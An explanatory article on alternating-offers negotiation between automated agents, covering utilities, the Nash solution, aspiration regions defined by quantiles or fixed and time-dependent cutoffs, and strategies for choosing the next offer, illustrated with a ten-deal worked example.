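# Alternating-Offers Negotiation Between Two Agents With Aspiration Regions

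## Two agents, a set of possible deals and a rule for taking turns

In alternating-offers negotiation, two parties try to reach an agreement by taking turns. One proposes a complete deal. The other accepts it, proposes a different deal or leaves, and they continue until either party accepts or leaves, or time runs out. Economists have long studied this procedure as a model of how people bargain over wages and prices. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have also written programs, called negotiating agents or simply agents, that carry it out on behalf of a person or a firm.

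Many of these agents have a minimum, the lowest value they will currently accept. The deals that meet an agent's minimum make up its aspiration region, and the agent proposes and accepts only deals in this region. Whether two such agents agree, and on what, depends on where their regions lie and how their minimums change over time.

### What the agents negotiate about

The issues in a negotiation are the things the agents have to settle. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* describe a job hunter and an employer negotiating two issues, the salary and the number of office days. A deal is a possible outcome with a value for every issue, so "two office days" is not a deal without a salary. The domain is the set of all deals the agents may propose. In *Automated Peer-to-peer Negotiation for Energy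 Contract Settlements in Residential Cooperatives* by Chakraborty, Baarslag and Kaisers (2019), households lend each other electricity, and the domain is every pairing of an amount of energy with a time for giving it back.

Domains grow by multiplication. Ten possible prices and five possible quantities make 50 deals, and each further issue multiplies the number again.

An agent compares deals by their utility, a number that says how good a deal is for that agent. Each agent has its own utilities and usually keeps them private. The most common way to compute them is a weighted sum. The agent scores the value that the deal gives to each issue, multiplies each score by a weight for the importance of that issue, and adds up:

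U(x) = w₁·v₁(x₁) + w₂·v₂(x₂) + … + wₙ·vₙ(xₙ)

Here x is the deal, xₖ is its value on issue k, vₖ is the agent's score for that value, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1.

When two agents weight the issues differently, both can do better than splitting the difference if each gives way on the issue it cares less about. Suppose the job hunter wants a high salary and few office days, and the employer wants the opposite. The job hunter puts a weight of 0.7 on office days and 0.3 on salary, while the employer does the reverse. Each scores its preferred end of an issue at 100 and the other end at 0. A low salary with few office days is then worth 70 to each, and a high salary with many office days is worth 30 to each. If the midpoints score 50, splitting the difference on both issues gives each 50.

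The weighted sum assumes that the value of one issue doesn't depend on the others. This assumption often roughly holds within a single negotiation but easily fails across several. In the competition's job-hunt scenario, the job hunter negotiates with one employer after another and receives only the utility of the best deal, so a second offer adds nothing unless it beats the first.

Each agent also has a reservation value, which is the utility it gets if there is no agreement, for example because it keeps its old job or buys from somebody else. An agent is better off leaving than accepting a deal worth less than this value.

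### Ten deals

In a small example, agents A and B can agree on any one of ten deals, labelled a to j, and each has a reservation value of 25. The gain in the table is a deal's utility minus 25.

| Deal | Utility to A | Utility to B | Gain of A | Gain of B | Product of gains | Pareto-optimal? | Beats both reservation values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 10 | 75 | −15 | – | yes | no |
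| b | 90 | 35 | 65 | 10 | 650 | yes | yes |
| c | 80 | 30 | 55 | 5 | 275 | no | yes |
| d | 75 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 1,750 | yes | yes |
| e | 65 | 55 | 40 | 30 | 1,200 | no | yes |
| f | 60 | 80 | 35 | 55 | 1,925 | yes | yes |
| g | 45 | 85 | 20 | 60 | 1,200 | yes | yes |
| h | 40 | 70 | 15 | 45 | 675 | no | yes |
| i | 30 | 90 | 5 | 65 | 325 | yes | yes |
| j | 10 | 100 | −15 | 75 | – | yes | no |

A deal is Pareto-optimal when no other deal is better for one agent and at least as good for the other. Three of the ten deals, c, e and h, are not Pareto-optimal, because both agents prefer b to c, d to e, and f to h. Across the remaining seven, in order from a to j, A's utility falls at every step and B's rises, so switching between any two of them helps one agent at the other's expense.

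Whether a deal is Pareto-optimal does not determine whether both agents would accept it. Deal a is Pareto-optimal because no other deal gives A as much as 100, but B would rather leave with 25 than take 10. Deal j has the same problem with the agents' roles reversed. Deals c, e and h are better than no agreement for both agents but are not Pareto-optimal. Only b, d, f, g and i meet both conditions.

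The Nash solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over their reservation values. Here that is f, with 35 × 55 = 1,925, slightly ahead of d with 1,750. Multiplying the gains has a practical advantage over adding them, because utilities have no natural unit and the ranking by product doesn't depend on the unit chosen. Tripling all of A's numbers, including the reservation value, would leave A's preferences unchanged. It would also triple every product, so f would stay on top. Deal f also has the largest sum of gains in the table, but after the tripling b would overtake it.

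### How the turns run

*Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) states the rules formally. An offer is a deal that one agent has proposed to the other. The protocol for two agents runs as follows.

1. One agent opens. There is nothing yet to accept, so it either makes an offer or walks away.
2. The other agent now has three choices. It can accept the offer, walk away, or make an offer of its own, which rejects the previous one and takes its place.
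3. After a new offer the turn passes back, and the first agent faces the same three choices.
4. The negotiation ends as soon as an agent accepts, an agent walks away, or the deadline passes. Acceptance makes the last offer the agreement. In the other two cases there is none, and each agent gets its reservation value.

Each turn counts as one round, although Aydoğan and colleagues give every agent a turn within each round. A deadline can be a number of rounds or an amount of clock time. The 2015 edition of ANAC, the yearly competition for negotiating agents, set a three-minute deadline. The protocol also works without a deadline.

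An agent can accept only the most recent offer. Suppose A proposes d, which is worth 60 to B, but B holds out for more and proposes g. A then proposes b, which is worth only 35 to B. B might now wish it had taken d, but it can no longer accept that offer. It can still get d by proposing it, but only if A accepts.

An offer also commits the agent that makes it. The protocol assumes that agents find their own offers acceptable, so the proposer never has to confirm. With two agents, the deal closes as soon as the other agent accepts. With more than two, an offer becomes the agreement once all the other agents have accepted it in turn. This general version is called the stacked alternating offers protocol.

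The 2017 paper also defines a protocol in which every agent makes an offer and then all agents vote on each one. This gives the agents more information about what the others would accept, but it requires more messages. In a test with three agents, ten scenarios and 600 negotiations under each protocol, the stacked protocol still produced higher social welfare, a measure of how well the agents do as a group. All the agents in the test conceded in the same fairly generous way, so the result may not hold for tougher agents.

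The rules fix who may act and what counts as an agreement. An agent's strategy determines which deals it proposes, when it accepts, and whether it ever walks away.

### From Nash to negotiating software

The formal theory of bargaining began with a model that has no turns. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people should expect to gain from a chance to cooperate, and answered by setting conditions that a sensible outcome should meet. The outcome should not depend on the units of utility, which are arbitrary. No other available outcome should be better for both people. If some options are removed but the chosen outcome is still available, it should remain the choice. If the situation is perfectly symmetric between the two people, they should gain equally.

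Together, these conditions select the outcome with the largest product of gains. To prove this, we can rescale the utilities so that each side gains exactly 1 from that outcome, which makes 1 the largest available product. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the available outcomes therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the two sides and has one edge along the line where the gains sum to 2. If every outcome in the square were available, the choice would have to be (1, 1), because the square is symmetric and the chosen outcome cannot leave room for both sides to do better. Removing the outcomes that are not actually available leaves (1, 1) in place, so by the third condition it is still the choice.

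The proof relies on lotteries between outcomes, which Nash counted as possible agreements. Allowing lotteries in the ten-deal domain would change the solution slightly. A lottery that gives f with probability 19/24 and d with probability 5/24 has expected gains with a product of about 1,938, just above the 1,925 for f alone. If the agents can propose only the ten deals, the Nash solution is f.

Nash's example was a barter between two men, Bill and Jack, who together own nine small objects, including a book, a bat, a pen and a knife. Each object can change hands or stay with its owner, so there are 512 possible exchanges. Each man's utility for a bundle is the sum of his utilities for the objects in it. In the solution, Bill gives up four of his five objects for three of Jack's four. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. The two men's utilities are measured in different units, so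 these numbers don't show that Jack got the worse deal.

Nash left out the process of bargaining. The Swedish economist Ingolf Ståhl modelled it in his book *Bargaining Theory* (1972), where two players bargain in rounds and must finish by a fixed time. *Ståhl's bargaining model* (1992) analyses a version in which the rounds run from 1 to some last round T, and both players get zero if they fail to agree. Because there is a last round, the players can work out what would happen there, then what each would accept one round earlier, and so on back to the first offer.

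In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) worked out which divisions of a pie two players would agree on if they took turns making proposals and delay left them worse off. His paper made alternating offers the standard model of bargaining in economics. Osborne and Rubinstein's *Bargaining and markets* (1990) is about two developments of the 1980s, one of which is the explicit treatment of time.

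Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, wrote *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) to advise one side of a real negotiation, where the other side may be neither fully rational nor open about what they want. His work led to the field of negotiation analysis, which taught negotiators to list their issues, score the possible values and know their reservation value before negotiating. Most negotiating software still starts with these steps. In 1998, Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings brought much of this approach to software, with formulas an agent can use to decide how much to concede as time passes or as its opponent concedes.

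By the end of the 2000s, researchers had many such strategies but no common way to compare them. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) began in 2010 with seven participants, and its organisers report more than 850 over 16 editions. In 2025, 142 researchers in 42 teams entered its two main leagues. In one, agents bought materials and sold goods in a simulated supply chain. In the other, each agent negotiated with several opponents in turn by alternating offers. The organisers scored entrants in this second league on their own utility and on how close their deals came to the Nash solution, even if the agents never computed it.

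Both 2025 leagues ran on NegMAS, an open-source Python library for building negotiating agents and simulating the settings they negotiate in. Its documentation lists stacked alternating offers as the most common of its protocols, and the library includes weighted-sum utilities. An older Java platform, Genius, hosted the competition in earlier years, and NegMAS can still run agents written for it. De Jonge (2025) keeps extending his free textbook, *Introduction to Automated Negotiation*. His latest addition, in November 2026, was a chapter on large and complex domains.

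### What an agent can do with half the table

Nash explicitly assumed that bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled, and have "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". Software agents normally lack this knowledge. Agent A sees its own column of the table, from 100 for deal a down to 10 for deal j, but not B's.

An agent that knows only its own gains cannot find the Nash solution, because doing so requires multiplying both agents' gains. A also cannot tell which deals are wasteful. It prefers b to c, but c might be much better for B and therefore a sensible concession. Suppose A makes the last offer before the deadline. If A knew B's utilities, it would propose b, which gives A 90 and B 35, more than the 25 B gets by refusing. Without that knowledge, A may well propose its favourite deal, a, which B would refuse, leaving both with 25.

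A program could pick the Nash solution if both agents revealed their utilities, but this would give them a reason to lie. If A claimed a reservation value of 40 instead of 25, the product of gains would be 35 × 35 = 1,225 for d and 20 × 55 = 1,100 for f. The program would choose d, and A would get 75 instead of 60. B has a similar incentive, and if both exaggerate enough, there may be no deal that seems to beat both reservation values. The competition's organisers planned a league for 2026 that rewards an agent partly for how well it misleads its opponent.

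Game theory can in principle handle private information by giving each agent a probability for every kind of opponent it might face, but the answers are much less helpful than in Rubinstein's model. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed in 1983 that bargaining between a seller and a buyer who each keep their valuation private can have several equilibria even with only two turns, so the theory no longer gives a single answer about what to do. An agent meeting a stranger also has little to base the probabilities on. Computation is another difficulty. When the 2025 competition had agents plan across a series of negotiations, the number of combined outcomes grew exponentially, and Aydoğan and colleagues report that running out of memory was the biggest challenge for the entrants.

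So designers use rules of thumb, which can do well. In the 2025 supply-chain league, the winners of both tracks relied on heuristics fitted to the task and did not try to model their opponents in detail, as had also happened the year before. Each agent in that league handles many negotiations at once in a crowded market, so the result is only indirect evidence about two agents negotiating alone. But the appeal of a simple rule is, if anything, easier to see with two agents. Each can set a minimum, propose only deals that reach it and accept any offer that does, using only its own column of the table.

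## What an aspiration region is

Chakraborty and colleagues define the aspiration region as the area of utility in which an agent "aspires to strike a deal". The lower edge of this region is the agent's aspiration value, a minimum utility that each agent sets for itself and keeps private.

As a set of deals, with α_A for A's aspiration value, A's region R_A is:

R_A = {x : U_A(x) ≥ α_A}

B's region is defined the same way, using B's utilities and aspiration value. Suppose A's aspiration value is 60 and B's is 55. Of the ten deals, A's region then contains a to f, and f only just qualifies because it is worth exactly 60 to A. B's region contains d to j, and e only just qualifies. The two regions overlap in deals d, e and f.

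### Two lines in a plane

We can plot each deal as a point, with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. Deal a is at the far right near the bottom, at (100, 10), and deal j is at the far left near the top, at (10, 100). A's aspiration value is a vertical line at 60, and A's region is everything on or to the right of that line. B's aspiration value is a horizontal line at 55, and B's region is everything on or above that line.

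The lines cut the plane into four parts. Deals d, e and f are in the upper right, where both agents get enough. Deals a, b and c are in the lower right and satisfy only A, while g to j are in the upper left and satisfy only B. The lower left is empty, so each of the ten deals is good enough for at least one agent.

If A lowers its aspiration value to 45, its line moves left and g enters the overlap, because g already lies above B's line. If A raises the value to 70, e and f leave the overlap and only d remains. A can move only its own line, and before the first offers it cannot tell which deals in its own region are also acceptable to B.

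The same region can have a much less regular shape when plotted by the issues under negotiation. Chakraborty, Baarslag and Kaisers plot one household's region with the amount of energy on one axis and the return time on the other. This household will lend energy with almost any return time, but will borrow only within a limited window. When they plot two households' regions together, the outlines cross in more than one place, and the agreement lies in one of these intersections. Two deals with very different terms can therefore both lie in the overlap.

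### Quantiles, fixed cutoffs and falling cutoffs

The agents of Chakraborty and colleagues set α indirectly by choosing a quantile, which is a position in the ranking of all possible deals. An agent with a quantile of 80% ranks every deal by its own utility and puts the best fifth in its region. The utility of the worst deal in that fifth is the aspiration value. In the ten-deal example, A's value of 60 corresponds to a quantile of 40%, because four of the ten deals are worth less than 60 to A. B's value of 55 corresponds to 30%.

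An agent with a higher quantile is choosier, or in the paper's terms less cooperative. For one household, a quantile of 80% gave an aspiration value of −1.18, and the best deals were worth about −1.0. These utilities are negative, but only the comparison between deals matters. Each utility is an average over possible futures (100 equally likely ones in the simulations), because the household doesn't know exactly how much power it will use or generate. A deal in the region is therefore good enough on average but may still turn out badly, for example on a cloudy day.

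The simplest alternative is a fixed cutoff. The designer picks a number, such as 60, and the agent treats every deal worth at least that much as good enough. *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (2020) describes agents of this kind, each with a minimum utility that an offer must reach. Such an agent can propose deals from best to worst until the other agent accepts one or no acceptable deals remain.

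A cutoff can also fall with time. The aspiration value then depends on the round t, and so does the region:

R_A(t) = {x : U_A(x) ≥ α_A(t)}

As long as α_A(t) never rises, a deal that has entered the region stays in it. If both agents start at 90, A's region is {a, b} and B's is {i, j}, so no deal is in both. If A later drops to 75 and B to 60, A's region grows to {a, b, c, d} and B's to {d, f, g, h, i, j}, and d becomes the first deal both would accept. Designers use various formulas to control how fast these values fall.

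An agent can concede without lowering its aspiration value. If A's value is fixed at 60, its region stays a to f, but A can offer a first, then b, and so on down to f, with each offer worth less to A than the one before. The households negotiate this way, starting with their best deals and going down to the quantile. Someone watching only the offers could not easily distinguish this from a falling cutoff, because in both cases the offers get steadily worse for the agent making them.

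### Four notions that are easy to confuse with it

Writers on negotiation use "aspiration", "target", "limit" and "reservation" loosely and sometimes interchangeably. Suppose A has an aspiration value of 60, opens by proposing a, and hopes to end up with d. The table lists four other notions and, for each, a deal that shows how it differs from the aspiration value.

| Notion | Meaning | In the example | A deal that shows the difference |
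|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation value | What the agent gets without an agreement | 25 for A | g gives A 45, which beats leaving but is below 60 |
| Opening offer | The first deal the agent proposes | a, worth 100 to A | b is in A's region, but A does not open with it |
| Final target | The utility the agent hopes to end up with | 75, from d | e gives A 65, which is enough to accept but short of the target |
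| Zone of possible agreement | The deals that both agents prefer to no agreement | b to i | a is in A's region, but B would rather leave |

An agent's outside alternatives determine its reservation value, but the agent chooses its aspiration value. A sensible agent sets its aspiration value no lower than its reservation value. If it sets the aspiration value far higher, it rejects deals that would leave it better off than walking away. With A at 60, those deals are g, h and i.

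Papers on negotiating agents sometimes use "reservation value" for the utility an agent gets if the negotiation fails, and sometimes for the minimum utility an offer must have, so it helps to check which one a paper means. *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* uses the term for the minimum, whatever the agent would get by leaving. Chakraborty and colleagues define it as the utility of exchanging no energy, but they also list a "reservation" percentage for each household that looks like its aspiration quantile.

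The zone of possible agreement is a property of the pair of agents. Babcock et al. (1995) call it the contract zone and define it as the range of settlements that make both sides better off than not settling. In the plane, its edges are the lines at the two agents' reservation values, both 25. The overlap of the aspiration regions has its edges at the aspiration values, so it can't be larger than the zone when both agents aim above their reservation values. In the example, the zone contains eight deals and the overlap contains three. The other five (b, c, g, h and i) would benefit both agents, but each is currently refused by one of them.

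Psychologists usually use "aspiration" to mean the final target. Thompson, in *The Impact of Minimum Goals and Aspirations on Judgments of Success*, studied negotiators who had both a minimum goal and an aspiration. Among negotiators with identical settlements, those with low aspirations felt more successful than those with high ones. Low minimum goals had the same effect, but it was weaker. So people can have two numbers in mind, one they need and one they hope for. A simple negotiating agent has only the minimum, so it treats a deal worth 60 and a deal worth 100 the same way if both meet it.

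"Region" has a second meaning in this field. *A Region-Based Multi-Issue Negotiation Protocol for Non-Monotonic Utility Spaces* (Lopez-Carmona, Marsa-Maestre and colleagues, 2011) uses it for an area of the domain that one agent offers to the other instead of a single deal. Once the agents agree on an area, they bargain over smaller areas inside it until the area is small enough to count as a deal. If they get stuck, they return to a larger area. An aspiration region, by contrast, is a private test that an agent applies to deals and never sends to anyone.

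### From psychology to software

In the 1930s, psychologists began to use "level of aspiration" for the performance a person aims for on the next attempt at a task. Herbert Simon brought the idea into the theory of choice in "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955). He thought that real people lack the information and computing power to compare all their options and pick the best, as economists usually assumed they did. He proposed that people instead divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and take the first satisfactory option they find. In one of his examples, a person selling a house sets an acceptance price each day and keeps the house if no offer reaches it. In Simon's account, the aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. He soon called this way of choosing "satisficing".

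A negotiating agent with an aspiration region decides which offers are satisfactory, much as Simon's house seller does. Unlike the seller, it also has to make offers when its turn comes, and it uses the same standard to decide what to propose.

Sidney Siegel, a psychologist, and Lawrence Fouraker, an economist, applied levels of aspiration to bargaining in their book *Bargaining and Group Decision Making* (1960). They used a bilateral monopoly, a market with one buyer and one seller, who had to agree on both a price and a quantity. Woznick's *The Effect of Power Distribution and Motivation Orientation on Negotiated Outcomes* (1978) describes the usual form of the bilateral monopoly experiment. Each side knows its own payoff from every possible agreement, and the two exchange written offers and counteroffers until they agree or the session ends.

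Siegel and Fouraker varied what the bargainers knew. In some pairs both people knew both sets of payoffs, in others only one did, and in the rest each knew only their own. Brooks summarises the results in *The Effects of Differential Utility Value Knowledge on Both Joint Payoff*. Joint payoffs were highest when both bargainers were fully informed and lowest when neither was. Fully informed pairs also made more modest opening offers and more often split the joint payoff equally. Siegel and Fouraker's explanation was that people who can see the other side's payoffs form realistic expectations of their own.

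This explanation goes further than the data. As Brooks points out, Siegel and Fouraker inferred the bargainers' expectations from their behavior rather than measuring them. Two later studies that Brooks reviews, from 1968 and 1972, found no significant effect of information on joint payoffs. Swinth (1969), in *Artifacts in the Siegel-Fouraker Study of Bargaining and Group Decision Making*, challenged another of Siegel and Fouraker's findings, that people who know only their own payoffs still tend to settle on the quantity that is best for the pair. He argued that artifacts in the results severely limit the conclusions they can support.

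The book also contained a theory of how aspirations change during bargaining, which predicts that a bargainer who meets a tough opponent will lower their aspirations and therefore concede more. MacMurray and Lawler (1986), in *Level-of-Aspiration Theory and Initial Stance in Bargaining*, noted that toughness can have this effect only if aspirations are not already fixed when bargaining starts. They suspected that aspirations become harder to change as bargaining continues, in which case toughness should work mainly in the early rounds.

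They tested this with 84 people, each playing a buyer of iron ore. The buyer started at $5 a ton and the seller at $12, and they had up to 17 rounds to agree. The seller was in fact a fixed program that conceded a total of either $1 (tough) or $3 (soft) over the first four rounds, then matched whatever the buyer conceded from the fifth round on. Over the whole negotiation, buyers conceded more on average to the tough seller ($2.99) than to the soft one ($2.48), as the theory predicts. In the first four rounds, however, they conceded less to the tough seller ($1.11) than to the soft one ($1.76).

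The early result fits the theory poorly, since aspirations should be easiest to move at that stage. The overall result also supports the theory less than it seems to. After four rounds the tough seller had $2 more left to concede, so buyers had to concede more to reach any agreement, as MacMurray and Lawler acknowledge. A buyer who wanted a deal before the last round might have behaved the same way without any change in aspirations. Like Siegel and Fouraker, MacMurray and Lawler observed concessions and had to infer aspirations from them. In software, the designer can read the aspiration value directly because it is a number in the program.

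Raiffa turned such ideas into quantities that a negotiator could write down. In *The Art and Science of Negotiation*, he gave the buyer and the seller of a single item each a reservation price and called the range between the two prices the zone of agreement. Negotiation analysis built several concepts from behavioural research into quantitative models, and *A Mobile Negotiation Agent Embedded Hybrid Online Purchasing System* lists reservation levels and aspiration levels among these concepts. A program can work with both levels once they are numbers on a utility scale.

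### Hard cases for the definition

In Chakraborty and colleagues' model, households propose deals down to their aspiration value but accept only offers worth strictly more, so they can propose a deal at the edge of the region but not accept it. If A followed this rule with an aspiration value of 60, it could propose f, which is worth exactly 60 to it, but would refuse f from B. This hardly matters when there are thousands of deals, but with only ten, A would turn down the Nash solution because B proposed it. Using "at least" for both proposing and accepting avoids the problem.

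A fixed cutoff has to be adjusted whenever the utilities are rescaled. Suppose A's designer doubles all of A's utilities, perhaps because a new version of the program scores deals out of 200. A's preferences don't change. With a quantile of 40%, A's region is still its best six deals, a to f, and the aspiration value automatically rises to 120. With a fixed cutoff of 60 that isn't doubled, the region grows to nine deals, a to i.

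A quantile region depends only on the order of the deals, so changing the utilities without changing that order leaves it the same. This makes quantiles attractive when the scores are rough or when their level shifts between negotiations. In one simulation, for example, the households could negotiate every 15 minutes for a week (672 sessions), and the value of a given loan changed with the forecast. A cutoff of −1.18 that let in the best fifth of the deals in one session might let in nearly all of them, or none, in another.

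Defining the region by a quantile causes problems when the list of deals changes. Suppose somebody adds ten deals that are worth 0 to both agents. Neither agent would want any of them, since leaving gives each 25. With a fixed cutoff, A's region stays the same. With a quantile of 40%, A's region has to hold the best 12 of the 20 deals, which means all ten original deals and two of the worthless ones, so the aspiration value drops from 60 to 0. Because the worthless deals are all tied at 0, the other eight also enter the region, and A would accept any deal in the domain.

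The added deals can decide whether an agreement is possible. If both agents use a quantile of 70%, A's region in the original domain is a, b and c, and B's is g, i and j, so they don't overlap. After the addition, each region holds six deals: A's is a to f, and B's is d and f to j. The agents can now agree on d or f. This goes against the spirit of Nash's condition on removing unchosen options, because options that nobody wants determine which deals an agent will take. A domain's designer affects the regions in the same way when choosing how finely to divide the issues, for example by listing return times every 15 minutes instead of every hour.

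One fix is to make the reservation value a floor, so that A never accepts a deal worth less than 25, whatever the quantile. This is easy and worth doing in any case, but A's region would still grow from six deals to nine when the ten worthless deals are added. A better fix is to leave out all deals worth less than the reservation value before ranking the rest. Worthless deals then have no effect, and A needs only its own utilities to do this.

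It does not help against deals that are very good for A and worthless to B. If ten deals worth 95 to A and 0 to B are added, A's best 12 of 20 are a, b and the ten new ones, and A's aspiration value rises from 60 to 90. If B has a fixed cutoff of 55, the two regions no longer overlap at d, e and f. A cannot filter out the new deals, because it doesn't know that B would never accept them.

A designer could instead place the cutoff at a fixed share of the distance between the reservation value and the best deal. A's cutoff of 60 is about 47% of the way from its reservation value of 25 to its best deal, worth 100. Doubling all the utilities, including the reservation value, or adding worthless deals would not change the region. However, one new deal worth 200 to A would raise the cutoff to about 107, above every deal in the original table. The same deal would move a quantile cutoff by at most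 one place in the ranking and would not move a fixed cutoff.

The choice therefore depends on whether the utility scale or the list of deals is more stable. If utility has a constant meaning, such as money saved, a fixed cutoff at or above the reservation value is safer, because changes to the list of deals don't affect it. If the scores shift between sessions while the options stay much the same, as with the households, a quantile makes more sense, provided that the reservation value serves as a floor.

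## Which offer to make next

An agent's aspiration region determines which deals it may propose, but the agent still has to choose one each turn. If it offers its most generous deals early, it may settle for less than the other agent would have given, but if it concedes too slowly, time may run out before they agree.

### From the top down

The simplest rule uses only the agent's own ranking of deals. Before the negotiation, the agent sorts the deals in its region from best to worst. It proposes the best one first and then moves one place down the list each turn.

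Suppose A has a cutoff of 60 and B a cutoff of 55, both follow this rule, and each accepts any offer in its region. A opens with a and B answers with j, followed by b and i, then c and g. A's fourth offer is d, which is worth 60 to B, so B accepts and A gets 75. If B opens instead, A accepts B's fourth offer, f, which gives A 60 and B 80. Opening is an advantage here because the agent that moves first is the first to offer a deal in the overlap, and it works down from the deals it values most.

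Some of these turns leave both agents worse off. When A moves from b to c, its own utility falls by 10 and B's falls from 35 to 30. Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov (2011), in *Let's dans! An analytic framework of negotiation dynamics and strategies*, call such a step an unfortunate move. They illustrate it with a case from Raiffa's book, in which a police union and a city disagree about nearly everything but both want to fire the police commissioner. If either side "concedes" on the commissioner, both lose. In earlier experiments they describe, people also made unfortunate moves, but less often than software agents. A can't spot such moves in advance without knowing B's utilities.

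A top-down agent can also run out of time when the list of deals is long. *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy* (de Jonge, 2022) includes tests on the Energy domain, which has 390,625 deals. If the other agent takes a second to answer each offer, a top-down agent can offer fewer than 200 of them in the competition's usual three minutes, and all of those will be close to its favourite.

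### Conceding by the clock

An agent can avoid this problem by tying its aspiration value to the time. Then it skips as many deals as it must to get down to a chosen level by the deadline. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, developed tactics of this kind in the 1990s for agents that bargain over a service one of them will provide to the other. A common formula is

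λ(t) = (α − β)(1 − (t/T)^(1/γ)) + β

Here λ(t) is the agent's aspiration value at time t, and T is the deadline. The value falls from α at the start to β at the deadline. (In this formula α is only the starting value, whereas α_A in the previous section was A's aspiration value itself.) The agent has made a share (t/T)^(1/γ) of its total concession by time t, so γ controls the shape of the fall.

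If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the agent will give up 0.6 in all. With γ = 1/5, the exponent is 5, so halfway through the available time the agent has made only (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%, of its concession and still aims for 0.98. With γ = 1, it has made half of its concession by then and aims for 0.70. With γ = 5, the exponent is 1/5, so it has made 87% of its concession and aims for 0.48.

In the ten-deal example, these values correspond to starting at 100 and ending at 40. The table shows how far A may go down its list at half time, and when f, the Nash solution, enters A's region.

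| γ | Shape | Aspiration value at half time | Worst deal for A in its region at half time | When f enters A's region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | Boulware | 98 | a | after 92% of the time |
| 1 | linear | 70 | d | after 67% |
| 5 | Conceder | 48 | f | after 13% |

When γ is below 1, the agent concedes slowly, and researchers call the shape Boulware. The name comes from Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive who made the unions one offer and then refused to change it. When γ is above 1, the agent concedes quickly, and the shape is called Conceder.

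If both agents use the same curve from 100 to 40, its shape affects when they can agree but not which deals they can agree on. In all three cases, the regions first overlap when both values reach 60, and the overlap contains d and f. With a three-minute deadline, two Boulware agents reach this point after about 166 seconds and two Conceders after about 24. The shape matters more when the agents' curves differ. If A is a Boulware and B a Conceder, B is willing to accept d early, A becomes willing after 84% of the time has passed, and they agree on d before A has to consider f.

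This is the attraction of being stubborn, but de Jonge notes that hard-headed agents sometimes get no deal at all, and which shape does best depends on the opponent. Waiting can also reduce the value of a deal. In domains with a discount factor δ, an agreement at time t (measured from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline) is worth U·δᵗ. With δ = 0.5, A's 60 from deal f is worth about 55 if the agreement comes after 13% of the time, and about 32 if it comes after 92%.

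### Deals that are worth about the same

An aspiration value rarely narrows the choice to a single deal. When A's aspiration value has fallen to 75, its region contains a, b, c and d. Deals c and d are worth nearly the same to A, at 80 and 75, but very different amounts to B, at 30 and 60. In a domain with thousands of deals, an agent may have hundreds whose values to it are within a point or two of each other, and it can choose among them with little loss to itself.

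One option is for an agent to propose the allowed deal that gives it the least utility. This requires no information about the other agent, and it works well when their interests are directly opposed, as in haggling over a price, because whatever one side gives up goes to the other. It works less well when there are several issues. At an aspiration value of 75, A would propose d, and at 60, f, which are both good proposals. But at 80, 65 and 40, A would propose c, e and h respectively, the three deals in the table that are not Pareto-optimal.

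If A can estimate B's utilities, it can instead propose whichever deal in its region seems best for B. With a correct estimate, A would propose b at an aspiration value of 80, d at 65 and f at 60. Barring ties, such a proposal is always Pareto-optimal, because any deal that was better for B and no worse for A would also be in A's region, and A would have proposed it instead.

The agent has to estimate its opponent's preferences from the opponent's offers. If an employer keeps asking for a low salary but varies the number of office days, salary probably matters more to the employer. One of the strategies that Hindriks and colleagues compare uses Bayesian learning to make this estimate. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about how the opponent weights and scores the issues, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities after every offer. If each hypothesis describes all the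 weights and scores at once, the number of hypotheses grows so quickly that the method becomes impractical with more than six issues. A second version learns about each issue separately, which keeps the calculation manageable but gives only an approximate answer.

Such methods need enough offers to learn from and an opponent whose offers reflect its preferences. In a short negotiation, or against an opponent that tries to mislead, the estimate may be little better than a guess. A wrong guess among deals that A values about equally uses up a turn on an offer that B will refuse, though it doesn't directly lower A's utility.

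Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002), in *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations*, proposed a method that requires less learning. The agent considers only deals that keep its own utility at the current level and proposes the one most similar to the opponent's last offer. The reasoning is that a deal close to that offer is probably good for the opponent too.

In the job-hunt example, suppose the employer has just proposed a low salary with many office days, and the job hunter wants a counteroffer worth about 65 or 70 to itself. A high salary with a middling number of office days is worth 65 to the job hunter, and a low salary with few office days is worth 70. The job hunter proposes the second deal because it matches the employer's offer on salary, while the first matches it on neither issue. The second deal is also better for the employer, worth 70 compared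 with 15 for the first, and the job hunter found it without estimating the employer's weights.

The trade-off strategy needs a sensible way to measure similarity. Prices and dates have a natural distance, but colours don't, so an agent that treats orange as close to red may be wrong about a buyer who loves one and hates the other. Hindriks and colleagues call an issue predictable if an agent can reasonably expect some general pattern in the other side's preferences, such as a seller wanting a higher price. They warn that the strategy can perform drastically worse when the assumed pattern doesn't match the opponent's real preferences. The strategy can't be used in the ten-deal domain, because the deals there have only letters for names and no issues to compare.

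The method also doesn't specify what the agent should do when it has no trades left to try at its current utility level. In the version Hindriks and colleagues tested, the agent then concedes a fixed 0.05 of utility and looks for trades at the new level.

### Answering concessions in kind

An agent can also let the other agent's behavior determine how fast it concedes. Under tit-for-tat, which de Jonge traces to work by Faratin and colleagues in the 1990s, an agent answers each concession with one of equal size and otherwise stands still, so a stubborn opponent can't extract repeated concessions without giving anything back. The drawback is that the agent can't take full advantage of a generous opponent, because it matches every step the opponent makes. If both agents use the rule, at least one has to concede unprompted at the start, or neither will ever move.

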